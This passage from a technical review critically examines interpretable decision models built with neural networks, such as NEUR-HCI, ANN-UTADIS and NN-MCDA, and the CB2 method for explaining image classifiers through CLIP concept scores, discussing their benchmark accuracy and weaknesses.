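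The training data can be yes-or-no labels, numerical scores or comparisons. For comparisons, the same network scores both options, and the error is

max(0, U(worse) − U(better) + margin)

With a margin of 0.05, the judgement "B over C" causes no error if B scores 0.60 and C scores 0.46. The judgement "A over C" causes an error of 0.05 if both score 0.46. (The paper prints the margin with a minus sign, which contradicts the purpose it states.)

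The constraints are built into the network, so the model is monotone throughout training and for every option, including those unlike any in the data. It can still learn the wrong weights if the data are poor or scarce.

### How accurate NEUR-HCI was

Bresson and colleagues tested the method on datasets with 4 to 15 criteria and 119 to 1,728 cases. They compared it with logistic regression, a plain neural network with one hidden layer of n² units, and choquistic utilitaristic regression (CUR), the 2014 method that learns value curves and a capacity together. The figures below are the percentages of yes-or-no predictions that were wrong on a held-out fifth of the data, averaged over 1,000 random splits. Both versions of NEUR-HCI shown learn their value curves.

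| Data set | Logistic regression | CUR | NEUR-HCI, flat | NEUR-HCI, tree | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer processors | 9.1 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Car evaluation | 11.0 | 8.4 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Lecturer evaluation | 16.1 | 14.3 | 13.5 | – | 13.5 |
| Car fuel consumption | 9.0 | 11.2 | 7.9 | 8.2 | 11.3 |
| House prices, Den Bosch | 16.4 | 23.5 | 13.2 | 13.5 | 14.3 |
| Mammography | 19.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 19.1 | 17.9 |
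| Journal ratings | 25.0 | 21.8 | 19.7 | 21.6 | 18.0 |
| House prices, Boston | 14.5 | 13.6 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 12.4 |
| Titanic survival | 20.2 | 18.5 | 19.3 | 19.4 | 18.2 |

The flat version made fewer errors than logistic regression on all nine data sets. The plain network beat the flat version on five, lost on three and tied on one. The average error rate over the nine data sets was 12.3% for the flat version and 11.9% for the plain network.

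The benefit of a tree is clearest in the car data. Of the roughly 346 cars in each test, the flat model misclassified about 18, the tree about 7 and the plain network 1 or 2. But this is a favourable case for a tree, because the labels themselves came from one. The UCI repository, which distributes the data, describes them as derived from a simple hierarchical decision model.

Most of the other trees were the researchers' own guesses, and some made the results worse. On the mammography data, the guessed tree raised the error from 16.6% to 19.1%. For the lecturer data, the researchers couldn't agree on a tree. They conclude that a flat model is better than one with an irrelevant hierarchy, so an analyst without an expert's tree should probably start with a flat model.

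Learning the curves also reduced the flat model's mean squared error when the task was to predict a numerical score. On the Boston houses, the error was 0.0157 with measurements that were only rescaled and 0.0072 with learned curves, compared with 0.0079 for the plain network.

Three further data sets are closer to ordinary MCDA, because each records one person's judgements of the quality of written arguments. NEUR-HCI, with a tree and learned curves, put 1.4%, 5.7% and 7.7% of pairs in the wrong order for the three people. The plain network misordered 1.6%, 5.9% and 7.4%, and a linear model misordered 2.0%, 6.5% and 9.4%.

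### Whether training finds the same model twice

Gradient training starts from random numbers, so separate runs can reach different solutions. Bresson and colleagues therefore trained a model on the processor data 100 times and compared its 21 parameters. The large parameters varied little between runs, and the largest averaged 0.169 with a standard deviation of 0.009. Some small ones were less certain. One averaged −0.007 with a standard deviation of 0.006, so an analyst shouldn't draw conclusions from its sign.

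They also report, in a footnote without figures, that training on artificial data exactly recovered the model that had produced the labels. This fits the later proof that such models are identifiable.

Both checks show that the training procedure is reliable on a given set of data. An expert would also want to know how much the parameters change with a different sample of decisions, especially with only 120 houses, and repeated training on the same houses can't measure that.

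The company can check the fitted car model by looking at a picture of it. In the model, safety is the most important criterion, followed by passenger capacity, and the two strongly reinforce each other. If the company disagreed, Bresson and colleagues would have it add examples of the effect it wants and retrain the model. This keeps the model consistent with its data, though an analyst may find it simpler to ask the company why it disagrees.

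### Criteria with a best value in the middle

The 2020 version of NEUR-HCI allowed only value functions that rise or fall throughout. Body temperature doesn't fit such a function, because a patient can be too cold or too hot. The group later extended the method to single-peaked value functions, which rise to a best value and then fall.

One way to form such a curve is to take the minimum of a rising curve and a falling one. As an invented example, suppose the first rises from 0 at 34 °C to 1 at 37 °C, and the second falls from 1 at 37 °C to 0 at 41 °C. A temperature of 36 °C is then worth 0.67, and 39 °C is worth 0.50. The model remains monotone in these values, so a patient whose temperature moves towards 37 °C never gets a worse score. A doctor can also check where training puts the peak, since a peak at 38.5 °C would mean that something is wrong with the data or the model.

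*Multiple Criteria Decision Analysis methods inspired by other sub-disciplines of artificial intelligence* (Martyn, 2023) describes two other treatments, both based on mathematical programming instead of networks. One fits the examples with curves that change direction as few times as possible. The other represents each curve as the sum of a rising part and a falling part, which makes the curve easier to explain. This form rules out very little by itself, because any curve made of straight segments can be split this way. Assuming that each curve has a single peak is much more restrictive, and it makes a small data set less likely to produce an accidental shape.

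### Additive and outranking models as networks

Martyn and his supervisor, Miłosz Kadziński, built networks for six families of decision model. The simplest, ANN-UTADIS, is an additive model for sorting. It learns where each value curve bends along with its other parameters, whereas classic UTA methods fix in advance where the curves can bend.

Each curve comes from a "monotone block", a hidden layer with non-negative weights. Each unit's output is 0 below one input value, 1 above a higher one, and rises in a straight line in between. On the flat parts, a small change in the input doesn't change the output, so the gradient used in backpropagation is zero and the unit can stop learning. To prevent this, Martyn gives the flat parts a slight slope at the start of training and gradually reduces it to zero.

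A further layer multiplies the curves by positive weights and adds them up. The program rescales the sum so that the worst possible option gets 0 and the best gets 1. It also learns the thresholds between categories. An option's training error is how far its score falls outside the correct category, or zero if the option is sorted correctly. For example, if the minimum for "accept" is 0.59 and the buyer accepted system C, which scored 0.58, the error is 0.01.

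The user sees only the finished curves. In an example with four criteria for hiring an employee, raising the first criterion from 0.8 to 1.0 makes a large difference, while raising the second from 0 to 0.1 hardly matters. Martyn calls the second criterion the least influential, but in the plotted curves it contributes up to about 0.15 and the fourth only about 0.08. Readers can catch this error because the curves are visible.

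The networks for outranking methods are deeper. ANN-ELECTRE has five hidden layers and learns how strongly a difference on each criterion counts for or against one option outranking another. It compares options in pairs, so the largest data set, with about 1,700 options, produces nearly 3 million comparisons. Its degrees of support and opposition are harder to follow than a sum of curves, but an analyst can still inspect the function for each criterion.

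Martyn and Kadziński tested the models on nine data sets with two categories and four to eight criteria. They trained on 80%, 50% or 20% of the data and repeated each test 100 times. One of their measures was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

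Five methods formed the best group on this measure: ANN-UTADIS; a network for the Choquet integral with no limits on its weights; ANN-PROMETHEE, another outranking model; choquistic regression; and kernel logistic regression, a flexible statistical method. ANN-UTADIS was also significantly better than two versions of UTADIS fitted by mathematical programming.

This is a strong result for an additive model, which has no interactions between criteria. It suggests that older additive models lost some accuracy because of their rigid curves and the way analysts fitted them. But choquistic regression, from 2011, was in the same group, so backpropagation isn't the only way to get such a result. The unrestricted Choquet network requires more caution because it isn't necessarily monotone without limits on its weights.

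Martyn gives three reasons for the advantage over ordinary UTADIS: the older versions minimise misclassification distances, which AUC doesn't measure; the new curves are more flexible; and small random changes to the training data reduce overfitting. The first can't explain much, since ANN-UTADIS minimises misclassification distances too. The other two are more plausible, particularly for the version of UTADIS that allows a bend at every observed value and can easily overfit.

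### Adding an unrestricted network

A different design keeps an additive model but puts a black box next to it. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A hybrid machine learning framework for analyzing human decision making*, call it NN-MCDA. Its score is

U(x) = α × [w₁v₁(x₁) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ)] + (1 − α) × f(x₁, …, xₙ)

The first part is a sum of value curves, which are polynomials that may rise and fall freely. The second part, f, is an ordinary neural network that takes in all the criteria and can represent any interaction between them. Training also sets α, which balances the two parts. The model is purely additive when α is 1 and purely a neural network when α is 0.

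Guo and colleagues predicted which of two universities had the better reputation among employers, and which of 17,696 mostly older Americans were at risk of depression. The table gives AUCs on held-out data for models using cubic polynomials.

| Task | Logistic regression | Additive model with free curves | NN-MCDA | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University reputation | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
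| Depression risk | 0.593 | 0.613 | 0.669 | 0.668 |

The hybrid matched the plain network on depression risk, but on university reputation it closed less than a third of the gap between the additive model and the network.

A user can read only the value curves. In the depression model, where α is 0.393, they show only part of how the model reaches a prediction. If the additive part gives a person +1 and the network gives −1, the total is 0.393 − 0.607 = −0.214. The prediction then goes against the curves, and the user can't see why.

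The curves may not even show whether a criterion raises or lowers the score. With a single criterion x and α = 0.5, an additive part of 2x and a network output of 0 give a score of x. An additive part of −2x and a network output of 4x give the same score. The displayed curve rises in the first model and falls in the second, although their predictions are identical. The training objective has no term that favors either model.

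Training often finds sensible curves. Guo and colleagues tested NN-MCDA on simulated data with known curves and interactions between pairs of criteria. It reproduced the rises and falls of all three curves, while linear regression got two of the directions wrong. With more complicated curves, NN-MCDA missed a turning point. These tests are encouraging, but a user with real data has no true curves to check the model's against.

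The same problem affects α, which Guo and colleagues treat as a sign of how complex a decision problem is. They recommend a simple additive model if α is at least 0.9 and suggest a black box if it is 0.1 or less. For the university data, α fell from 0.90 with straight lines to 0.50 with quadratic curves and 0.44 with cubic ones, although the data were the same. One might have expected the additive part's share to grow, since each change gave it more freedom.

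They also suggest a penalty that pushes α towards 1 when the decision maker wants a more readable model. But larger outputs from the network can offset its smaller share. At α = 0.9, the network's share is 0.1, so an output ten times as large contributes as much as the original would with a full share. To work as intended, the penalty would have to limit the network's actual contribution to the score.

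The depression model shows that a visible curve is useful but has to be read carefully. Its curve for age dips below zero and crosses back at 71.58 years, and Guo and colleagues say that the risk doesn't increase with age before that point. But a curve must already be rising to cross from negative to positive, so on their curve the risk starts to increase before 71.58 years.

Martyn criticises NN-MCDA for being hard to interpret and for not letting the user require a criterion to be monotone. Guo and colleagues consider it an advantage that criteria need not be monotone, because real preferences can change direction. Their argument is reasonable for a criterion such as company cash reserves, where both too little and too much may be bad. But a bank would want monotonicity guaranteed for a criterion such as missed loan payments.

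### Penalties for breaking expert rules

Marco Repetto's *Multicriteria interpretability driven deep learning* takes a softer approach to expert knowledge. It leaves the neural network's structure alone and changes the training objective. In simplified form, training minimises

prediction error + λ × violations of expert knowledge

Suppose a bank's experts say that more debt should never improve an applicant's chance of a loan. If the network's probability of approval rises by 0.03 when an applicant's debt goes up, that rise adds to the penalty. λ sets how much accuracy the bank will give up to avoid such rises, and when λ is 0, the experts' statement has no effect.

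This is useful when experts know the direction of only some inputs. A bank with 30 inputs might be sure about five and have no opinion on the others. It can specify those five directions and learn the rest from the data, without designing a tree or finding a direction for every input.

The people overseeing the model can read the experts' statements and test how often the network breaks them, but not see how it combines the inputs. A penalty also makes violations less likely but doesn't rule them out, especially for applicants unlike those in the training data. Even a few violations may be too many for a bank that has promised customers that paying off debt will never count against them.

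### Learning rules from a trained network

The opposite strategy is to train an unrestricted network first and explain it afterwards. Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026) did this with preferences for Italian recipes in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*. They asked 54 people to rank recipes, which produced 210 pairs per person, each labelled as a preference for one recipe, a preference for the other, or uncertain. The researchers then trained a separate network for each person. On average, the networks labelled 82.7% of held-back pairs correctly.

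To explain a network, they recorded its answers for pairs of recipes and gave the pairs and answers to ILASP, a program that learns logic rules from examples. The rules score recipes by their features, and the recipe with the lower score wins. One typical set of rules favours vegetables, meat and difficult recipes, and penalises stewed recipes and first courses that contain dairy products. The rules have an order of priority, so a lower one matters only when the higher ones leave a tie.

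Anyone can understand such rules, but for the ten people whose networks were most accurate, the rules agreed with the network on only 65% to 74% of pairs. If the best set of rules agrees with a network on 74% of pairs, and the network agrees with the person on 83%, the rules might match the person's preferences on as few as 57% of the same pairs.

Explanations of single comparisons agreed with the network more often. For each pair of recipes, Fossemò and colleagues made altered copies of both and learned rules from the network's answers to those copies. Agreement rose to between 80% and 94% with moderate changes, and to about 98% with tiny ones. But with tiny changes, the network can give the same answer for over 90% of the copies, so a single rule is usually enough to reproduce its answers. The 98% figure is therefore weak evidence that the rules capture why the network preferred one recipe.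 The researchers also left out the 5% to 10% of cases in which ILASP found no rule.

With 190 pairs, ILASP needed about six hours to find the rules for one network. Combining the recipe features into a few composites beforehand cut this to less than a minute. The resulting rules were about the composites, and translating them back into ingredients meant dropping the features that contributed least.

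ILASP learned rules directly from people's answers, without a network. These rules correctly predicted 77.5% of held-back answers, only about 5 percentage points below the networks' average, but took 43 hours to find. A faster version reached 72% in about a minute. Because the rules are the model, the explanation they give always matches its predictions.

The comparison isn't exact because the 77.5% comes from the ten people whose networks did best, and the networks' lead for those people was probably larger. Still, Rudin's advice to look for a readable model first seems right for someone with a few hundred comparisons. Explaining the network afterwards makes more sense if an organisation already uses it and can't replace it, or if an auditor has no access to the original data.

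### Whether readability costs accuracy

The tables above only partly support the common claim that a model has to be less accurate to be readable. Purely linear models often lost several percentage points of accuracy. Allowing curved value functions and interactions between pairs of criteria recovered much of that loss, and on some data sets the constrained model was more accurate than the plain network. One likely reason is that monotonicity holds in those data, so requiring it keeps the model from fitting noise in a small sample.

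Performance did drop on the car data, where the tree made almost five times as many errors as the plain network, and on university reputation, where the network stayed well ahead of NN-MCDA. A company may not mind rejecting one suitable car in fifty, but the same gap in a medical test could matter a great deal.

The benchmarks are too small to show reliably which of two models is better when their error rates are close. Each test set from the Den Bosch data has only 24 houses, so one house changes the error rate by more than 4 percentage points. The error rates of the plain network and the flat NEUR-HCI differ by 1.1 points on this data, or about a quarter of a house per test. Averaging over 1,000 splits makes the estimates more stable, but every split reuses the same 120 or so houses.

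Noise in the data also hides differences between models. Martyn found contradictory judgements in all nine data sets he used. When two identical options have different labels, every model must get at least one wrong. On the lecturer data, NEUR-HCI and the plain network both had an error rate of 13.5%, which may mean both were close to the best possible result.

The choice of data also favours monotone models, because the inputs in these standard MCDA benchmarks mostly have a natural direction. Bresson and colleagues inferred each direction from the data, whereas a decision maker would state it beforehand. Some of the datasets record outcomes rather than decisions. The Titanic data, for example, show who survived, which didn't depend on any expert's preferences.

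The competing models are also dated. The plain network in the NEUR-HCI tests had a single hidden layer. None of the three sets of experiments on decision models included gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees and have long been among the strongest methods for tabular data. The experiments also predate recent versions of TabPFN, a network pretrained on a very large number of artificial tables to make predictions from small real ones. A model that matches a one-layer network might perform much worse than these methods, particularly on tables with tens of thousands of rows, where a flexible method has enough data to learn complicated effects.

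A more informative test would have experts state the direction of each criterion and draw the tree before anyone looked at the results. Researchers would then compare the decision models with current tabular methods on the same splits of data that record both real decisions and their outcomes. The outcomes would let them check whether a flexible model's extra accuracy comes from making better decisions or from copying the decision makers' mistakes more closely.

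## Explaining an image classifier with a decision model that imitates it

The models in the last section started from tables of named measurements. A photograph has no such table, so Atienza and colleagues use a second neural network to make one. Their method, Cut the Black Box (CB2), explains an already trained image classifier, which they call the teacher. The student, a decision model, imitates the teacher's outputs but works from scores for named concepts, such as "trailer", instead of pixels.

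CB2 has three steps:

1. Turn each photograph into a list of concept scores.
2. Train the student to reproduce the teacher's outputs from those scores (distillation).
3. During the same training, make the student's inner nodes match the teacher's last hidden layer as closely as possible (alignment).

### How CLIP scores a concept

The scores come from CLIP, a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One network converts a picture into a list of numbers, and the other converts a phrase into a list of the same length.

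In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million pictures from the internet and the texts that accompanied them. In each batch of 32,768 pairs, training raised the similarity between each picture and its own text and lowered its similarity to the other 32,767 texts. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the lists of numbers that CLIP computes for the picture and the text, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

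CLIP can then classify a picture by comparing it with the name of each class. This method matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a standard image collection, without using any of the 1.28 million ImageNet pictures that ResNet-50 was trained on.

CB2 compares the picture with phrases for properties instead of class names. For a photograph x and a concept c, the raw score is

r(c) = ⟨φᵥ(x), φₜ(c)⟩ / ‖φₜ(c)‖

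Here φᵥ(x) is the picture's list and φₜ(c) the phrase's list. The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the results, and ‖φₜ(c)‖ is the length of the phrase's list. A softmax then makes all the scores positive and makes them add up to 1:

score(c) = exp(r(c)) / Σ exp(r(k)), summed over all concepts k

Atienza and colleagues use this score as the photograph's value on criterion c. Nobody has to label example pictures of "trailer", because CLIP connects words to images.

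The softmax has two drawbacks. First, its result depends heavily on the scale of the raw scores. *CLIPScore* (2021), which uses a smaller version of CLIP to grade picture captions, found no negative cosines and multiplied them by 2.5 to spread them over the range from 0 to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a photograph of a truck has cosines of 0.27 for "trailer", 0.25 for "wheels" and 0.15 for "claws". A softmax of these values gives 0.35, 0.34 and 0.31, which barely distinguishes a truck from a cat. Radford and colleagues multiply the cosines by a factor learned in training and capped at 100. A factor of 100 gives 0.88, 0.12 and almost 0. CB2's formula uses the length of the picture's list instead of this factor.

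Second, one concept's score can't rise unless others fall. Suppose the wheels become easier to see and their cosine rises to 0.27. With a factor of 100, "trailer" and "wheels" now both score 0.50. If a student computes "truck" as 0.7 × trailer + 0.3 × wheels, its score falls from 0.65 to 0.50, although wheels count in favour of a truck. The student is monotone in the concept scores, but the fall in "trailer" outweighs the rise in "wheels". As with the copied option in AHP, adding a near-duplicate such as "lorry trailer" to the dictionary would lower the score of "trailer".

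### One tree for each class

The student has a separate tree for every class, so it has ten for CIFAR-10. Each tree has two levels of 2-additive Choquet integrals. The lower nodes combine a few concepts each, and the top node combines their results into a class score H between 0 and 1. The student predicts the class with the highest score. In the paper's small example, seven concepts are split among three lower nodes, which take two, three and two concepts. The software is NEUR-HCI.

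Distillation trains all the trees together on the teacher's outputs. If tⱼ is the teacher's probability for class j, the usual form of the error is

L_distill = −Σ [ tⱼ ln Hⱼ + (1 − tⱼ) ln(1 − Hⱼ) ]

where the sum runs over all classes and training pictures. If the teacher gives "truck" a probability of 0.9, a student score of 0.6 adds 0.55 to the error. A score of 0.9 adds 0.33, the lowest possible amount. The paper prints the formula without the minus sign and with H and t in each other's places, and Labreuche repeats it in his slides. It is probably a slip. Even with the minus sign restored, the printed version would push the student's score to 1 whenever the teacher's probability was above one half.

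The teacher's probabilities contain more information than a label. For example, probabilities of 0.85 for "truck" and 0.10 for "car" also indicate that the picture looks somewhat like a car.

### Matching the inner layers

Two models can give the same outputs for different reasons, as Rudin argued about ProPublica's imitation of COMPAS. To guard against this, Atienza and colleagues compare z, the values in the teacher's last hidden layer, with s, the values of the student's Choquet nodes. Two further networks translate between the layers. The encoder α predicts z from s, and the decoder β predicts s from z. Together they form what the paper calls an auto-encoder. The alignment error is

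L_align = Σ ( ‖s − β(z)‖² + ‖z − α(s)‖² )

and training minimises

L = a × L_distill + b × L_align

The researchers choose a and b by trying many combinations.

A low alignment error means that each layer's values can be predicted from the other's, but it doesn't show that the two models reach their outputs in the same way. Suppose one of the teacher's hidden units responds to shiny metal, one of the student's nodes responds to wheels, and every training photograph has both or neither. The translators could then predict each from the other perfectly, even though the teacher doesn't use wheels. The difference would show up only in a picture that has one without the other, such as a photograph of a metal statue.

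The translators are also ordinary neural networks, so a person can't easily read them. An earlier version, in *Cut the Black Box* (Sebag, 2023), used a simpler link that approximated each hidden unit by a weighted sum of concept scores, with a penalty that pushed most weights towards zero. The resulting short sum shows which concepts a hidden unit is associated with, but it can't represent more complicated connections.

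### What a random tree leaves of expert strategy

CB2 uses random, balanced trees instead of trees drawn by an expert, so "trailer" may by chance share a node with "claws" rather than "truck cab".

The student model contains little of an expert's strategy, because nobody stated a preference, compared two options or confirmed a weight. An expert could choose the dictionary of concepts, but in the experiments a large language model wrote one dictionary, and the other combined a public database of general knowledge with frequent English nouns and adjectives. Any strategy the student captures is the teacher network's. CB2 takes the form of its model from MCDA, with non-negative weights and a formula for the importance of each concept.

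That formula gives each concept's Winter value. Atienza and colleagues report that Winter values change only moderately when they retrain the student with the same tree. A different random tree might change them more. Two concepts can have their own minimum or maximum term only if they share a node, so the tree determines which interactions the student can represent directly.

Sebag proposed building the tree by grouping related concepts, and Labreuche lists learning the tree as future work. Atienza and colleagues suggest varying the tree at random and looking for associations between concepts that persist across trees. This seems the most useful next step. An analyst could train fifty student models, each with a different tree, and report only the conclusions that hold in nearly all of them, much as robust ordinal regression does with weights.

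### Trucks and T-shirts

In the "truck" tree for the ResNet-18 teacher on CIFAR-10, four concepts (delivery branding, truck cab, trailer and heavy-duty tyres) account for about 75% of the importance. The rest is a residual spread over all the other concepts. The residual is below 20% for "deer" but about 60% for "cat", so the short explanation of "cat" leaves out most of the importance.

The list for "deer" consists mainly of "grazing", so Atienza and colleagues infer that the classifier may fail on a deer at the beach. This is a good use of the method because the explanation suggests a test that anyone can run on the classifier itself.

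The 75% is a share of the model's weight, not the share of truck photographs whose classification these concepts determine. The Winter value also averages over imaginary cases in which several concepts have a score of 1 at once, which the softmax makes impossible.

Some of the explanations are nearly circular. The researchers removed class names and synonyms from the dictionary to prevent this, yet the main concept for "cat" is "domestic cat breeds" and the main one for "horse" is "domestic horse breeds". CLIP probably scores "domestic cat breeds" much as it would score "cat". With such phrases, the student can classify pictures almost as CLIP does from class names, so a reader learns little from the explanation about how the teacher recognises a cat.

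The T-shirt example comes from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small black-and-white pictures of clothing. Writing s₂ to s₅ for the values of four lower nodes, the student's score is

H = 0.86 max(s₂, s₄) + 0.07 s₄ + 0.04 max(s₃, s₄) + 0.02 max(s₄, s₅) + a remainder below 0.01

The concepts with the most weight in nodes 2 and 4 include graphic T-shirt design, short sleeves, V-neck, sleeveless style and denim. The two nodes are substitutes, so a high value on either is enough. For example, if we invent values of 0.5 for node 2, 0.2 for node 4 and 0.1 for the others, the score is 0.46. Raising node 4 to 0.5 increases the score only to about 0.50, but lowering node 2 to 0.2 instead reduces it to 0.20.

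The random tree may have scattered the useful concepts over two nodes, in which case either node would be enough, though a reader might conclude that there are two styles of T-shirt.

The paper draws this formula as a pie chart. The angle of each slice shows a term's weight, the radius shows the term's value for the image being classified, and the filled area is supposed to show the total score. If the radius is proportional to the value, a term with a value of 0.5 fills only a quarter of its slice, so the chart makes middling values look too small.

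Atienza and colleagues also respond to criticism of Shapley values. They think the problem criticized arises when the absence of a property best explains a class, and they consider it unimportant for images. Their T-shirt model is something of a counterexample, since "sleeveless style" describes an absence. CB2 can handle it only because the dictionary happens to contain a phrase for it.

### How accurate the students are

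Atienza and colleagues used three teachers: ResNet-18, VGG (an older design), and a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and processes them somewhat as a language model processes words. CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST have 10 classes each, CIFAR-100 has 100 and Tiny ImageNet has 200. The table shows the share of test pictures that each model labelled correctly.

The last column follows from the two accuracies. The models give different labels whenever only one of them is right, and the share of pictures where this happens must be at least the difference between their accuracies. A teacher with an accuracy of 0.93 and a student with an accuracy of 0.56 can therefore give the same label on at most 63% of pictures.

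| Pictures | Teacher | Dictionary | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | Class-specific | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | General | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | Class-specific | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | Class-specific | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG | Class-specific | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
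| CIFAR-100 | Vision transformer | Class-specific | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Vision transformer | Class-specific | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Fashion-MNIST | ResNet-18 | Class-specific | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Fashion-MNIST | ResNet-18 | General | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Fashion-MNIST | VGG | Class-specific | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Vision transformer | Class-specific | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.59 |

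The method works best in the first row, where the student is more accurate than its teacher. A decision tree with the same concept scores reaches only 0.81. Two versions of an earlier concept-based method reached 0.77 and 0.87, though with different concepts. All the students do much better than guessing, even on Tiny ImageNet, where a random guess is right once in 200 pictures, but most are far less accurate than their teachers.

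### Why accuracy drops

For datasets with many classes, Atienza and colleagues attribute the result to the dictionary, which lacks the refined concepts needed to tell similar classes apart. On Fashion-MNIST, they attribute it to CLIP, which learned from a different kind of picture. They say the result also depends on the teacher and the size of its last hidden layer.

Students were less accurate when their teacher's last hidden layer was larger. That layer has 64 units in the ResNet teacher, 284 in the vision transformer and 512 in VGG. The students' accuracies, in the same order, are 0.91, 0.85 and 0.70 on CIFAR-10, and 0.56, 0.47 and 0.40 on Fashion-MNIST. Within each dataset the students share the same dictionary and CLIP, so neither can explain these gaps. A likely cause is that a larger layer is harder to match, which leaves the student less freedom to get the outputs right, but three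 teachers are too few to be sure.

The dictionary is a less convincing explanation for the fall from 0.91 to 0.37 on CIFAR-10. Sebag's earlier student models used 2,096 common English words, also without synonyms of the classes, and labelled about 90% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. The comparison isn't exact, because they had different teachers and used a linear layer or an ordinary neural network instead of Choquet trees, but it suggests that general words carry enough information. The Choquet student may be unable to use that information, because "feather" can't count directly against "truck" when every weight has to be positive. Training a linear model on the same concept scores would show how much of the fall is due to the Choquet trees.

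### The test for teacher bias

CB2 also includes a test for bias in the teacher, called a lesion study in the paper. The researchers train a second student with b = 0, so that it imitates the teacher's outputs but not its hidden layer. They then compare each concept's Winter value in the two students. In an invented example, "waistband" has a value of 0.30 for the class "coat" with alignment and 0.15 without it, a difference of +0.15.

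The paper seems to give two opposite interpretations of such a difference. Where it defines the test, a higher value with alignment means that the teacher may give the concept too much attention. In the results, the same difference suggests that the teacher "might be overlooking this concept", which ordinarily means missing it. VGG's treatment of "waistband" is one of the examples.

The researchers probably meant "overlooking" as "looking too much", since they write "underlooking" for the opposite case. On that reading the two passages agree. But in the discussion they call V-necks and long sleeves "neglected" by the vision transformer, and then say that crew necklines are, "conversely", not sufficiently taken into account, which means the same thing. A user should therefore go by the definition and the sign of the difference, not the wording of the examples.

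The comparison lacks an unbiased reference, because the student without alignment still learns from the teacher's outputs. Sebag gives the example of a classifier that recognises ships by the sea around them. If this affects the teacher's outputs, both students will give "sea" a high value and the difference between them could be zero, in which case the test would miss the bias. A student that learned from the correct labels would be a better reference.

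The difference could also arise because alignment and imitation pull the weights in different directions. Researchers could check the test by planting a known bias and seeing whether the test detects it. For instance, they could train a teacher on pictures in which every truck stands under a blue sky.

### Whether a poor imitation can explain its teacher

Atienza and colleagues write that the student's lower accuracy on Fashion-MNIST doesn't seem to affect the relevance of its explanations. The T-shirt formula, for example, sounds sensible even though it comes from a student that labels at least 37% of pictures differently from its teacher. The bias findings are based on the VGG and vision transformer students, which label at least 51% and 41% of pictures differently from their teachers, respectively.

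The best argument for their view is that noisy inputs can make predictions inaccurate without hiding which concepts matter. If CLIP measures "short sleeves" badly on tiny grey pictures, the student will mislabel many shirts but may still find that short sleeves favour "T-shirt". This could justify some trust in the concepts with high values. It doesn't support conclusions about concepts with low values, because a concept that CLIP can't detect will get little weight even if the teacher depends on it.

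Relevance is also the wrong standard for an explanation of the teacher, because short sleeves are relevant to T-shirts whatever the teacher does. The language model that wrote the dictionary had already linked the two before any student was trained. With the general dictionary, "cute" gets a very high value for both "cat" and "dog", which Atienza and colleagues trace to the texts CLIP was trained on. The teacher may not make this association, but a reader of the explanation would think it does.

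Researchers have recently tried to reduce this dependence on outside concepts. MIT's *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* describes a method that extracts concepts from the target model itself and translates them into plain language. Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2026), in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, try to do without CLIP's scores.

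High accuracy doesn't prove that a student is faithful either. Sebag's students labelled about 91% of test pictures correctly but gave the same label as their teachers on only about 79%. So on at least 12% of pictures, the student was right and the teacher was wrong. The student can't explain those mistakes, which are what someone inspecting the teacher most needs to understand.

Atienza and colleagues define agreement between student and teacher as a measure, but they report only accuracy in their tables. For the successful CIFAR-10 student, the two models' accuracies are consistent with anything from 80% to 98% agreement, so its explanations are reasonable hypotheses about the teacher. The explanations for Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are too weak to support claims about how the teacher works.

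An auditor could make better use of CB2 by showing an explanation only when both models give the same label, and by testing the important concepts directly on the teacher. One way to test them is with concept activation vectors, an older method that Atienza and colleagues describe. It makes a picture of a zebra "less striped" inside the classifier and measures how far the probability of "zebra" falls. They object that this shows that stripes are necessary but not that they are sufficient. The objection is fair, but the test does measure how the teacher itself responds to a change made inside it.

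## Decision models that predict from what a deep network supplies

CB2 can misdescribe its teacher because the teacher still makes the decisions. Another design removes this risk by having the decision model predict the class itself. The deep network only describes the photograph with concept scores, and the formula that people read picks the class from those scores. If the scores are wrong, even a sensible formula gives a wrong prediction, or a right one with a false explanation.

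### Concept bottleneck models

In a concept bottleneck model, a deep network turns an image into concept scores, and a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, predicts the class from those scores alone. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the term in 2020. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a red ball, which gets high scores for "sphere" and "red". If the network mistakes red for orange, a user can correct the score, and the formula recalculates the class.

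*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes three ways to train the network and the formula. Engineers can fit the formula to people's concept labels, separately from the network. They can train the network first and then fit the formula to its scores. Or they can train both together, so that the network also learns from errors in predicting the class. More recent models take their scores from CLIP, as CB2 does.

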